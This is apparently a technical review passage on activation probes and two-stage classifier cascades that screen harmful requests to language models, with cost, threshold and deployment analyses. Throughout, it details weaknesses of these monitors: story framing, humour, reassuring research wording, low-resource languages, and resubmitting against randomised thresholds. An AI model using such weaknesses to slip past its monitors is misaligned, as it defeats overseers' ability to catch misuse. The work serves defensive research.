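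However, these probes gave the harmful request in a pair the higher score in 82.9% to 92.9% of cases. This is compatible with the poor results at a fixed threshold, because the topic can affect the score more than the intent does. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests in a pair about explosives score 3 and 2, and those in a pair about locks score 1 and 0. The probe has ranked both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about locks also blocks the legitimate one about explosives.

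Other kinds of probe, including small neural networks, blocked fewer legitimate requests in Schwarz's tests but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. These probes were all trained on the broad data, so the results don't show how well training on matched pairs would work. In Kale and Vishwanath's work on prompt injections, adding matched harmless cases greatly reduced false alarms, which is encouraging. But writing and checking such pairs takes expert time, because an error in either half teaches the probe the wrong boundary.

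Policies that depend on who is asking are harder still. A developer may want to answer a detailed question about a pathogen from a vaccine laboratory but refuse it from an anonymous user. If the text is the same in both cases, the activations are too, so the probe gives the same score. It can distinguish the two users only if the conversation states who the user is and the training data contains both versions with different labels. Even then, anyone can claim to work in a laboratory. It is probably better to have other software, not the probe, check the account and apply a different threshold. Published tests of such policies are scarce, and Schwarz's pairs are only a partial substitute because the two requests in each pair are worded differently.

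### Misleading words

McKenzie and colleagues hand-wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts to find weaknesses in their attention probe for high-stakes conversations. They describe examples but don't give error rates, so it isn't clear how common each failure is.

- **Alarming words in harmless text.** The probe gave a high score to someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit. When the researchers deleted the word "emergency", it classified the message as low-stakes.
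- **Humour.** Joking sometimes lowered the scores of serious messages. The researchers think the monitored model may have misjudged the user's intent.
- **Respectable language.** Describing a crime as something to be done responsibly could make the probe miss it.
- **Serious content inside harmless text.** A request for a holiday itinerary followed by a request for help harassing people got a reduced score.

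The researchers traced one of these errors to the probe's attention weights. In a request about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" had a high danger score, but the probe put most of its attention weight on reassuring words about research, so the combined score was low.

Some of these failures probably come from the training data. The word filter described earlier didn't remove every telltale word from GPT-4o's messages, and the probe still sometimes gave a low score to a serious situation in which the user called a wound minor. Adding training examples that use such words in both serious and trivial situations should weaken the association between the words and the score. These examples cost little to generate, but the developer first has to find out which words mislead the probe.

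The probe also did worse than nearly all the language models on messages about mental health, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. Its scores on these messages were badly calibrated.

### Other languages

McKenzie and colleagues generated their training messages in English, French, German and Hindi. When they trained a probe on one of these languages and tested it on another, its accuracy hardly changed.

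That result may not extend to languages with much less training text. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained linear probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. They ran the experiment with two sets of harmless prompts. The easy set contained ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful prompts. The hard set came from XSTest, a public collection of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous requests. The table gives AUROCs for probes on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

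| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe seems to work in every language on easy prompts, but on hard ones it is barely better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results.

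Bad translations could produce the same pattern, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 and 0.019 in the other two. Another possible cause is that the model splits words in some languages into many more tokens, with Telugu needing about eight for each English word. But on Qwen, Hindi needed more tokens than Amharic, and its AUROC fell far less. The study's 450 prompts and nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

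Balani and Panda wrote their paper partly in reply to Aziz and colleagues, who had found that probes transferred well across 23 languages while the models' refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models still recognised harm and needed only a different threshold, which could be set with a few examples in each language. But the harmless prompts Aziz and colleagues used were easy. A new threshold doesn't change how a probe ranks prompts, so it can't improve an AUROC of 0.561.

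*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili kept less than 10% of the models' internal refusal signal for English, for most combinations of language and model. A probe wouldn't necessarily lose as much, because a model's activations can represent harm separately from the decision to refuse.

The natural remedy is to add labelled examples in the weaker languages, including hard negatives, but the teacher may not label them well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study of 28 languages in which language-model judges had trouble with harm that depends on context, such as subtle insults. Newer safety classifiers cover up to 119 languages, but they rely heavily on machine-translated English data. A developer would therefore need native speakers to check the labels, which costs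 far more than translation.

### Text from unfamiliar sources

Researchers thought to test all of these classes. To estimate how a probe will handle text that nobody anticipated, they can leave an entire dataset out of training and test the probe on it.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples in all. He works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. With the usual method, which trains and tests on different examples from the same datasets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn, the AUROC was 0.912. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points.

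Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from the activations was right 96.6% of the time. The gap remained on datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, so the shortcut isn't confined to the single-class ones. Part of the fall in AUROC may also come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, whose scales can differ.

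Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and removing the directions in the activations that identify the source. None closed the gap. The extra training runs needed to test a linear probe this way take little compute. Improving the result seems to require training text from more sources, ideally including the setting where the probe will be used. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 such examples helped.

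Fomin's probes were better than Llama Guard and a prompted Llama model at detecting instructions hidden in documents and in the output of software tools, when thresholds were set so that each method flagged the same share of harmless prompts.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a much larger drop. Probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data, and a few were wrong almost every time. Guessing would get about half of a balanced test set right, so accuracy near zero suggests that some test sets contained mostly one class and the probe assigned nearly everything to the other. A badly placed threshold could cause this even if the probe's scores still ranked requests usefully.

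### Finding the cause of a failure

When a probe does badly on some class of request, the cause may be its architecture, its training data, its threshold or its teacher classifier, and each needs a different fix. A developer can identify the cause by changing one of these at a time. This requires a few hundred human-labeled examples of the class, some of which must be kept out of training.

| What the developer does | What to look for | Likely cause |
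|---|---|---|
| Compares the teacher's verdicts with the human labels | The teacher makes the same mistakes as the probe | Errors inherited from the teacher |
| Chooses a new threshold for this class alone | Errors fall sharply | The threshold |
| Adds correctly labelled examples of the class and retrains the same kind of probe | Errors fall on the examples kept out of training | A gap in the training data |
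| Keeps the training data and changes the combination rule, the layers or the size of the probe | Errors fall | The probe's form |

If the teacher's label is correct and none of the other changes help, the activations may not contain the necessary information, or the probe may be too simple to extract it. The request then has to go to a model that can classify it correctly.

Long training texts and a better combination rule each fixed most of the attention probe's misses on long inputs. The attention probe could therefore handle long inputs, but it hadn't learned to from short examples. Long training texts helped less elsewhere, reducing the miss rate from 35.91% to 29.34% on multi-turn attacks and from 43.39% to 35.50% on stories. None of these probes can have picked up Flash's mistakes, because Flash didn't label their training data.

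McKenzie and colleagues couldn't try adding some of the mental health messages to the training data, because they had reserved that whole dataset for testing. GPT-4o had also labelled the messages, so an error that the probe learned from GPT-4o would count as a correct answer.

The excess flags on harmless science at Anthropic look more like a limitation of the probe's form or of the activations than of the training data, because the separate classifiers learned from the same exchanges and flagged fewer scientific requests. Neither hard labels nor more of the same exchanges improved the probe overall, although either could still have changed how it handled scientific requests. Retraining the probe with several hundred harmless questions from working chemists and biologists would be a better test.

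## How does a cascade decide which cases go to the expensive classifier?

A developer can't know in advance which live exchanges the probe will misjudge, so a cascade uses the probe's score to choose which exchanges the expensive classifier should check. The probe is the first stage and the expensive classifier is the second. Passing an exchange from the first to the second is called escalation.

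### Three routing rules

The simplest rule has one threshold, $\tau$. If $s$ is the probe's score for an exchange, then

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \text{ask the second stage} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

Both Cunningham, Peng and colleagues and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use this rule. The probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't block one. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some computation but doesn't by itself cause a user's request to be refused, so the developer can set $\tau$ much lower than for a probe that works alone.

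Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$, which also let the probe block exchanges:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le t_0 \\ \text{ask the second stage} & \text{if } t_0 < s < t_1 \\ \text{block} & \text{if } s \ge t_1 \end{cases}$$

The first version of the cascade put the two thresholds at equal distances on either side of the probe's usual threshold, at $t - \delta$ and $t + \delta$. When $\delta$ is 0, the probe decides every case, and as $\delta$ grows, the second stage decides more of them. A later version allowed unequal distances, because the probe may be more reliable on one side than on the other, and because a missed attack and a false alarm don't matter equally.

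McKenzie and colleagues rank all the exchanges by probe score and escalate the $k$% nearest the median to the second stage. With $k = 20$, these are the exchanges between the 40th and 60th percentiles. They centered the range on the median rather than on a score of 0.5 because their probes were poorly calibrated. They also tried escalating the exchanges with the highest or lowest scores, but the median rule gave the most consistent results.

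The median rule suits their test sets because half the examples in each are high-stakes. If the probe ranks well, the median falls roughly between the low-stakes and high-stakes cases. On live traffic, where perhaps one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is clearly harmless. If all the harmful exchanges rank in the top 1%, the rule escalates none of them until $k$ exceeds 98. A developer who wants to escalate uncertain cases on live traffic should center the band on a decision threshold instead.

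### Uncertain scores and suspicious scores

A score is uncertain if the exchange could easily belong to either class, and suspicious if it is high compared with the scores of ordinary traffic. Scores on live traffic are often both. As calculated earlier, a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples can give an exchange a score of 0.99 when the true chance of harm is about 1%. That exchange is among the most suspicious of the day but is probably harmless.

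One threshold is the right choice in that situation, because every high score is worth checking with the second stage. Suppose the probe escalates 55,000 of a million exchanges, and 500 of those have extremely high scores. Blocking those 500 automatically would save less than 1% of the second stage's work and would block some legitimate requests from chemists or security researchers.

Two thresholds make more sense when the probe's highest scores are nearly always right, or when a large share of the traffic is harmful, as in a queue of exchanges that users have already reported. They also help when the probe is more reliable than the second stage on extreme scores, because the second stage would otherwise overturn some of the probe's correct verdicts.

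A cascade can escalate cases by topic instead of by harm score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage for its ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 is a topic classifier, which checks, for instance, whether the content concerns biology. A topic trigger escalates every homework question about cells, so it probably sends more harmless traffic to the second stage than a harm score would. But the first-stage classifier only has to identify the topic, which is easier than detecting the user's intent.

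### What a cascade costs

Let $c_1$ be the cost of the first stage per exchange, $c_2$ the cost of the second, and $e$ the escalation rate, the share of traffic that goes to the second stage. The average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Compared with running the second stage on everything, the cascade is cheaper by a factor of

$$\frac{c_2}{C} = \frac{1}{c_1/c_2 + e}$$

Anthropic's production probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. If the probe's own compute is negligible, the cascade reduces compute by a factor of $1/0.055$, or about 18, compared with running the expensive classifier on all traffic. Including the probe's compute changes this factor by less than 1%, using the corrected estimate from earlier that a probe needs about one 12,000th of the operations of a small classifier. The cascade's total compute therefore depends almost entirely on the escalation rate, and halving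 that rate would roughly halve the total.

A small language model uses much more compute as a first stage than a probe does. In an earlier cascade, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a first-stage classifier that needed about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade used $1/3 + 0.10$, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Replacing the first stage with a probe, which adds almost no compute, and escalating 5.5% of traffic reduces the total from 43% to 5.5%. This factor of about 8 matches the reduction they report between the two systems.

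Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the same formula, but count only harmless exchanges in the escalation rate because harmful ones are a negligible share of traffic. Their second stage was a classifier as large as the monitored model. The table uses their illustrative compute figures to show how much traffic each first stage could escalate within a fixed compute budget. The budget is given relative to the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic.

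| First stage | Its own cost | Can escalate on a 10% budget | Can escalate on a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Model with one retrained layer | 4.25% | 5.75% | 0.75% |
| Medium separate classifier | 9% | 1% | Over budget |

The model with one retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the moving-average probe was best on budgets below 5%. As the last column shows, the retrained layer uses up most of such a budget before it escalates any cases.

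The formula assumes that the second stage uses the same amount of compute on every exchange, but a language model uses more on longer text. If the escalated 5.5% of exchanges are twice as long as the average exchange, they contain 11% of the tokens, and the saving falls from 18-fold to about 9-fold. A developer should therefore measure $e$ as a share of tokens.

### What a cascade can catch

If the second stage decides alone, the cascade catches a harmful exchange only when the probe escalates it and the second stage then flags it. Suppose the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 90% of those. The system's recall, the share of all harmful exchanges it catches, is

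$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

So the system catches 85.5% of them. Improving the second stage cannot raise this above 95%, because the second stage never receives the other 5%.

The 90% here applies to the exchanges that the probe escalates. A developer may know only that the second stage catches 90% of all harmful exchanges when it runs alone. In that case, the cascade's recall depends on how the misses overlap:

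- If the second stage would have caught everything the probe fails to escalate, the cascade catches 85%.
- If the misses are independent, it catches 85.5%.
- If the second stage would have missed everything the probe fails to escalate, it catches 90%, so adding the probe loses nothing.

The limit also applies to each kind of request separately. A probe might escalate 95% of harmful exchanges overall but only 60% of those written as stories. The cascade would then miss at least 40% of harmful stories, however good its second stage is. Kramár and colleagues found that their probe did worst on attacks written as stories.

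A developer should therefore choose the escalation threshold differently from the threshold for a probe that works alone. Anthropic set the threshold for a standalone probe based on the share of ordinary traffic it was willing to refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues started from harmful examples when they set the threshold for the first stage of their earlier cascade, and chose one that flagged the vast majority of their internal red-team data. This threshold resulted in an escalation rate of about 10%.

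McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could serve as initial filters at false positive rates of 20–40%, where they catch many more high-stakes cases than at 1%. At those rates, a cascade would cut the cost of running the second stage on everything by a factor of only 2.5 to 5. A more accurate probe lets the developer reach the same recall while escalating fewer cases, which reduces spending on the second stage.

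### Combining the two scores

Once the second stage has scored an exchange, the system has two scores and needs one verdict. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues discard the probe's score and let the second stage decide alone. McKenzie and colleagues average the two probabilities:

$$s_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{probe}} + s_{\text{classifier}})$$

The production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues takes a weighted average of the logits:

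$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table applies these rules to invented scores. The last column converts the weighted logit back into a probability.

| Probe | Second stage | Second stage alone | Average of probabilities | Weighted average of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

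In the last row, the probe assigns a probability of harm close to 1 and the second stage assigns one below 0.5, so the system allows the exchange if the second stage decides alone. The average of the probabilities is slightly above 0.5, but the weighted logit is strongly positive because logits keep growing as a probability approaches 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9.

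Averaging makes the final verdict depend on the probe's logit as well as the second stage's. Suppose the system blocks exchanges with a final logit above 0. If the probe's logit is 3, the system clears the exchange only when the second stage's logit is below about −3.7, and if the probe's logit is −1, it blocks the exchange only when the second stage's logit is above about 1.2. Averaging can catch some attacks that the second stage alone would have missed, so the 90% in the recall calculation may rise. The 95% ceiling stays, because the system averages logits only for exchanges that the probe has escalated.

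The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 may only compensate for a difference in scale between the two sets of logits, so they don't show that Anthropic trusts the probe more. In tests on red-team exchanges, equal weights were close to the best for this pair.

A difference in scale between the two stages' scores also matters if the system ranks all exchanges together, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their tests. Escalated exchanges then have the average of the two scores, while the rest keep the probe's score. If the second stage tends to give higher scores than the probe, escalation alone moves an exchange up the ranking.

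### Why a cascade can beat its own expensive classifier

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that cascades that ran their best classifier on only some of the traffic often did slightly better than that classifier alone, even though the second stage made its decisions without the probe. They attribute this to the two stages making uncorrelated errors. With a low enough threshold, the probe clears many of the harmless exchanges that the second stage would have flagged by mistake, and very few of the harmful ones that the second stage would have caught.

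Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. The second stage alone catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless exchanges. A probe in front of it escalates 95 of the harmful exchanges, but only 600 of the 1,000 harmless ones that the second stage would have wrongly flagged.

| | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 90 | 1,000 |
| Cascade, same second-stage threshold | 85.5 | 600 |
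| Cascade, lower second-stage threshold | 91.2 | 1,000 |

At first the cascade catches fewer harmful exchanges and raises fewer false alarms. The developer can then lower the second stage's threshold until the false alarms return to 1,000. If the lower threshold raises the second stage's catch rate on escalated harmful exchanges from 90% to 96%, the cascade catches 91.2 harmful exchanges on average, more than the second stage did alone.

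The gain depends on the probe clearing enough of the second stage's false alarms. If the probe had escalated all 1,000, the cascade would have lost some harmful exchanges without removing any false alarms. The ideal probe would clear the harmless exchanges that the second stage flags and miss only the harmful ones that the second stage would have missed anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured lower rank correlation between the two sets of scores on attacks, but this doesn't show whether a probe disagrees with the second stage in this way.

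### How Google chooses pairs of thresholds

With two thresholds, a developer has to choose a pair. Kramár and colleagues describe a method that begins by sending every exchange in a labelled data set to the second stage, then works out what happens if the probe takes some of them over. Six invented exchanges, sorted by probe logit, are enough to show how it works:

| Exchange | Probe logit | Truth | Second stage's verdict |
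|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | Harmless | Harmless |
| B | −2 | Harmless | Harmful (wrong) |
| C | −1 | Harmful | Harmful |
| D | 1 | Harmless | Harmless |
| E | 2 | Harmful | Harmless (wrong) |
| F | 4 | Harmful | Harmful |

Used alone, the second stage makes two mistakes, and the probe makes at least one wherever the developer sets its single threshold. If the probe allows A and B, blocks E and F, and escalates C and D, the cascade makes no mistakes and calls the second stage only twice.

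To find such a pair in a large data set, the method computes two running totals. Let $\ell_i^-$ be the loss if the probe allows exchange $i$, $\ell_i^+$ the loss if it blocks it, and $\ell_i^{\text{LLM}}$ the loss if the second stage decides. For $N$ exchanges sorted from lowest to highest score, the changes in total loss when the probe takes over the $k$ lowest or the $k$ highest are

$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_i^- - \ell_i^{\text{LLM}}\right), \qquad R(k) = \sum_{i=N-k+1}^{N}\left(\ell_i^+ - \ell_i^{\text{LLM}}\right)$$

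If every mistake counts as 1, then $L(2) = -1$ in the example because the probe corrects the second stage's mistake on B, and $R(2) = -1$ because it corrects the mistake on E. Adding both to the original two mistakes gives zero. The paper calculates the actual losses with the same weighted error it uses throughout.

Each pair of thresholds gives one level of compute use and one error rate, so a finite data set yields scattered points with gaps between them. The developer can fill the gaps by choosing randomly between two pairs for each exchange. If one pair uses 2 units of compute and has a 3% error rate, and another uses 10 units and has a 2% error rate, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average of 6 units and a 2.5% error rate. Changing the coin's bias can give any point on the straight line between the two pairs.

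Choosing randomly between two fixed options can even correct more mistakes than a single fixed option that saves the same number of calls. In the example, letting the probe allow only A saves one call and corrects nothing. On average, flipping a fair coin to decide whether the probe allows both A and B or neither also saves one call, but it corrects half a mistake.

The method therefore replaces $L$ and $R$ with their lower convex hulls, the lowest curves that such mixing can reach. Each hull is made of straight segments whose slopes give the extra loss per call saved. Taking the segments from both hulls in increasing order of slope gives the lowest loss for each number of calls. The slowest step is sorting the exchanges by score, so the method is practical for large data sets.

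The shortcut is slightly inexact when the probe decides nearly every case, because it can mix settings in which the probe would have to both allow and block the same exchange. For the six exchanges above, it gives an estimate of two-thirds of a mistake with no calls to the second stage, but the probe alone makes at least one mistake. A developer who plans to escalate very few exchanges should check the chosen pair directly.

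Randomising between two pairs is never necessary for the lowest error rate, because it averages their error rates, and an average can't be lower than both. Kramár and colleagues also recommend fixed pairs for security, because an attacker who meets a random rule can resubmit the same request until it gets through. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time.

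More elaborate systems train a model to select which cases to escalate, or train the first stage to give low-confidence scores to the cases that should be escalated. These systems might do better than any pair of thresholds, but they need more training, whereas thresholds work with any probe a developer already has.

### Results on fixed test sets

All four studies tested cascades on fixed collections of exchanges. The escalation rates differ widely, and so do the measures of success.

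| Study | Second stage | Share escalated | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Fully fine-tuned classifier as large as the monitored model | Under 10%, implied by the cost | Over 10 times cheaper with no significant loss |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 1%, implied by the cost | 100 times cheaper and more robust than the second stage alone |
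| Kramár and colleagues | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% or about 3% | About 50 times cheaper with a lower error than Flash alone |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, among others | 40% in the example they give | Same performance as the second stage alone |

Anthropic's 2025 result applies to its two best first stages, the moving-average probe and the model with one retrained layer. The "over 10 times" figure is an estimate that assumes the illustrative compute overheads in the earlier table. A probe would probably escalate fewer exchanges in ordinary traffic than among this test's harmless but dangerous-looking prompts, so the cascade would use less compute than the test suggests.

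The 2026 study's 100-fold saving comes from red-team exchanges, not live traffic. For escalated exchanges, the cascade's final score was a plain average of the two classifiers' logits. In a separate comparison, where both classifiers scored every exchange, the researchers tuned the weights on the test set. That makes those combined classifiers look slightly better than they would on new data, but it doesn't affect the cascade, because a plain average has no weights to tune.

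The second stage accounts for nearly all of such a cascade's cost, so a 100-fold saving means escalating only about 1% of traffic. The production system escalates 5.5%, which gives an 18-fold saving by the same calculation. The systems differ in other ways, and the production system's larger published savings include those from a cheaper second stage. Still, a developer planning a budget should use the escalation rate from live traffic.

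Kramár and colleagues at Google label their best cascade as sending 8% of queries to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade. It costs one-fiftieth as much as Flash, which would mean sending 2% of queries if they all cost the same. Differences in prompt length might explain part of the discrepancy, because some test prompts have about a million tokens and others have a few dozen. A cascade that escalates mostly short prompts can send 3% or even 8% of queries to Flash for 2% of the cost.

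There is only weak evidence that this cascade is more accurate than Flash. The error bars overlap, and the researchers warn against reading much into the ranking of the methods. They drew the curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, so picking the lowest point on the curve favours the cascade. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter.

The error bars rely on an approximation that treats the cascade's error as the average of the probe's and Flash's errors, weighted by the share of queries each one decides. With 8% of queries escalated, that average would be about 2.6%, worse than Flash's 2.04%. The cascade's claimed improvement over Flash depends on it doing better than this average, so the error bars don't directly test that improvement. The results also use the weighted error, whose totals don't match the stated weights, as shown earlier.

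The curves show that escalating more exchanges eventually made the results worse, because past a certain point the cascade was sending exchanges to Flash that the probe had been judging better. Cascades with Flash also beat those with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the researchers favored Pro by not counting the cost of the text it writes while reasoning.

McKenzie and colleagues varied the share of cases escalated to the second stage from 10% to 100% and measured the mean AUROC over their six test sets. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, escalating the 40% of cases with probe scores nearest the median matched the performance of running Llama on everything and reduced compute 2.5-fold. When the second stage was better than the probe, the cascade typically reduced compute two- to threefold at equal performance.

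Weak second stages also helped. Alone, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B did worse than the probe, yet a cascade of the two beat both. As with Anthropic's averaged logits, this suggests that the two make different mistakes. But no cascade exceeded the peak performance of the best second stage, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. These savings are small compared with Anthropic's and Google's partly because half of the test examples were high-stakes, so a large share of them needed the second stage.

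### The second stage need not be the teacher

None of these four test cascades distilled a large classifier into a probe and then used the same classifier as the second stage. Only Anthropic's 2026 probe was distilled from a safety classifier, and its second stage was a different, smaller classifier. In the other three studies, the second stage supplied none of the probe's training labels.

The second stage can be a different model from the teacher. The teacher labels each training exchange once, so it can be slow and expensive, but the second stage runs on live traffic, often while a user is waiting. A different model can also correct some of the mistakes the probe learned from its teacher, which the teacher would repeat.

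Using the teacher does make the cascade's behaviour easier to predict. If the teacher decides alone, the cascade can flag only exchanges that the teacher would have flagged. In the earlier example, the probe flags 50,000 exchanges, including 950 of the 1,000 that the teacher would flag, so the cascade would flag those 950 and no others. This suits a developer who is satisfied with an existing classifier and only wants to pay less for it. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest spending some of the savings on a stronger second stage, such as a larger model or human reviewers.

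### Adding computation within the probe

A cascade doesn't need a second language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, describe a probe that does more computation when its first answer is unclear. They call it a truncated polynomial classifier. It averages the activations over the prompt into one vector $x$, starts with an ordinary linear probe, and adds terms of higher order:

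$$P_n(x) = b + w \cdot x + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot x)^k$$

Here $n$ is the highest order the probe evaluates and $R$ is the number of components in each order. The vectors $u_{k,r}$ and the weights $\lambda_{k,r}$ are learned during training.

A linear probe adds up the evidence from each activation separately, while the higher-order terms can respond to combinations. Suppose one activation is high when text mentions dangerous chemicals and another is high when it requests instructions. Either is common in harmless text, but the two together are more worrying. If $u \cdot x$ adds the two activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, its square is $x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, and the $2x_1x_2$ term is large only when both activations are large.

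Giving every pair of activations its own weight would take about 29 million weights at the width of Gemma 3 27B, and doing the same for every triple would take 155 billion. The formula instead builds each order from $R$ weighted sums, so each order adds only about 344,000 weights when $R = 64$.

The probe stops as soon as its probability falls outside the range from $\tau$ to $1 - \tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 and the linear part gives a logit of 0.3, which is a probability of 57%. This is between 20% and 80%, so the probe computes the second-order term. If that term adds 2, the logit becomes 2.3 and the probability 91%, so the probe stops and classifies the prompt as harmful. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the probe always stops after the linear part, and if $\tau$ is 0, it always uses every term. The probe is applying a two-threshold rule repeatedly, so a harmful prompt still gets through without further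 checks if the linear part gives it a probability of 1%.

Each partial sum has to work as a classifier on its own, and training only the complete polynomial wouldn't guarantee that. Oldfield and colleagues therefore train the linear probe first, then add the higher-order terms one at a time, freezing each term before training the next. A developer can add another order later without changing the classifications of the shorter versions, or skip the stopping rule and evaluate a fixed number of orders for every prompt, choosing a higher number for stricter protection.

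These classifiers were trained on WildGuardMix using activations from four open models with up to 30 billion parameters. With a fixed number of polynomial orders, their accuracy on particular categories of harmful prompt was up to 10% higher than a linear probe's on some models, and up to 6% higher than that of small neural networks of equal size. Typical gains were smaller. With early stopping, the classifiers performed on par with the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt on average than a linear probe.

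Early stopping saves very little computation here, because even the whole polynomial takes little. With $R = 64$ at Gemma's width, each extra order takes about 700,000 operations per prompt, while a 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion per token. The main benefit is a more accurate probe that doesn't need a second model. But every order uses the same averaged activations, so the higher orders can't recover a short dangerous passage that averaging has diluted in a long prompt. Oldfield and colleagues see their method as compatible with the other cascades, with a language model as the final stage for prompts still unclear after the last term.

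## What does it take to run such a probe on live traffic?

Live traffic contains very few attacks, changes from week to week and arrives without labels. The most detailed public figures on a probe under these conditions come from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who ran their production cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They used shadow mode, in which a system scores real exchanges without affecting what users receive.

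The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole cascade flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the cascade cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so 0.05% isn't the false positive rate. But if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, at most 100 of those 500 flags are correct. A shadow run also can't measure how many attacks the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

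The researchers compared the new system with three earlier ones:

| System | Compute relative to the oldest system | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new system is about 40 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier and 8 times cheaper than the earlier cascade. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their system added 23.7% to the cost of the model it guarded. If the oldest system here added the same percentage, the new one would add about 0.8%. This figure is rough because the two systems guarded different models.

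Refusals did not improve in the same way. The new cascade refuses about 140 more exchanges per million than the earlier one, which refused 0.036% of traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues emphasise a comparison with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for an older system, but they also rebuilt that system, and their version refused only 0.073%. The new cascade refuses about a third less than the rebuilt version.

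The paper doesn't explain why the new system refuses more than the earlier cascade. One reason may be that the probe, whose logit counts for more than half of the final score, tends to flag harmless science. The traffic may also have differed. According to a caption, the refusal rates come from each system's first week after deployment, but according to the main text, the 0.05% comes from the month-long shadow run.

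### Probes in other products

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the misuse probes now deployed in public versions of Gemini. Like the probes in the paper, the deployed ones are meant to detect cyberattacks, but their design may differ. The paper's error rates come from test sets, not from deployment.

Anthropic has extended its probes from weapons to cybersecurity. It introduced six cybersecurity probes with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Cyber Security News, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was also expanding its ability to block traffic it identifies as malicious. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model with stronger hacking skills, Anthropic used probes to monitor three categories of cyber activity and gave access only to vetted partners, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, an online summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its abilities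 and safeguards). *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's probes act before the user receives an answer.

OpenAI uses probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to watch its own AI agents for unauthorised actions, a different task from screening users' requests. The probes are the first stage of a system that passes suspicious cases to language models for investigation. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The language models must account for nearly all of that.

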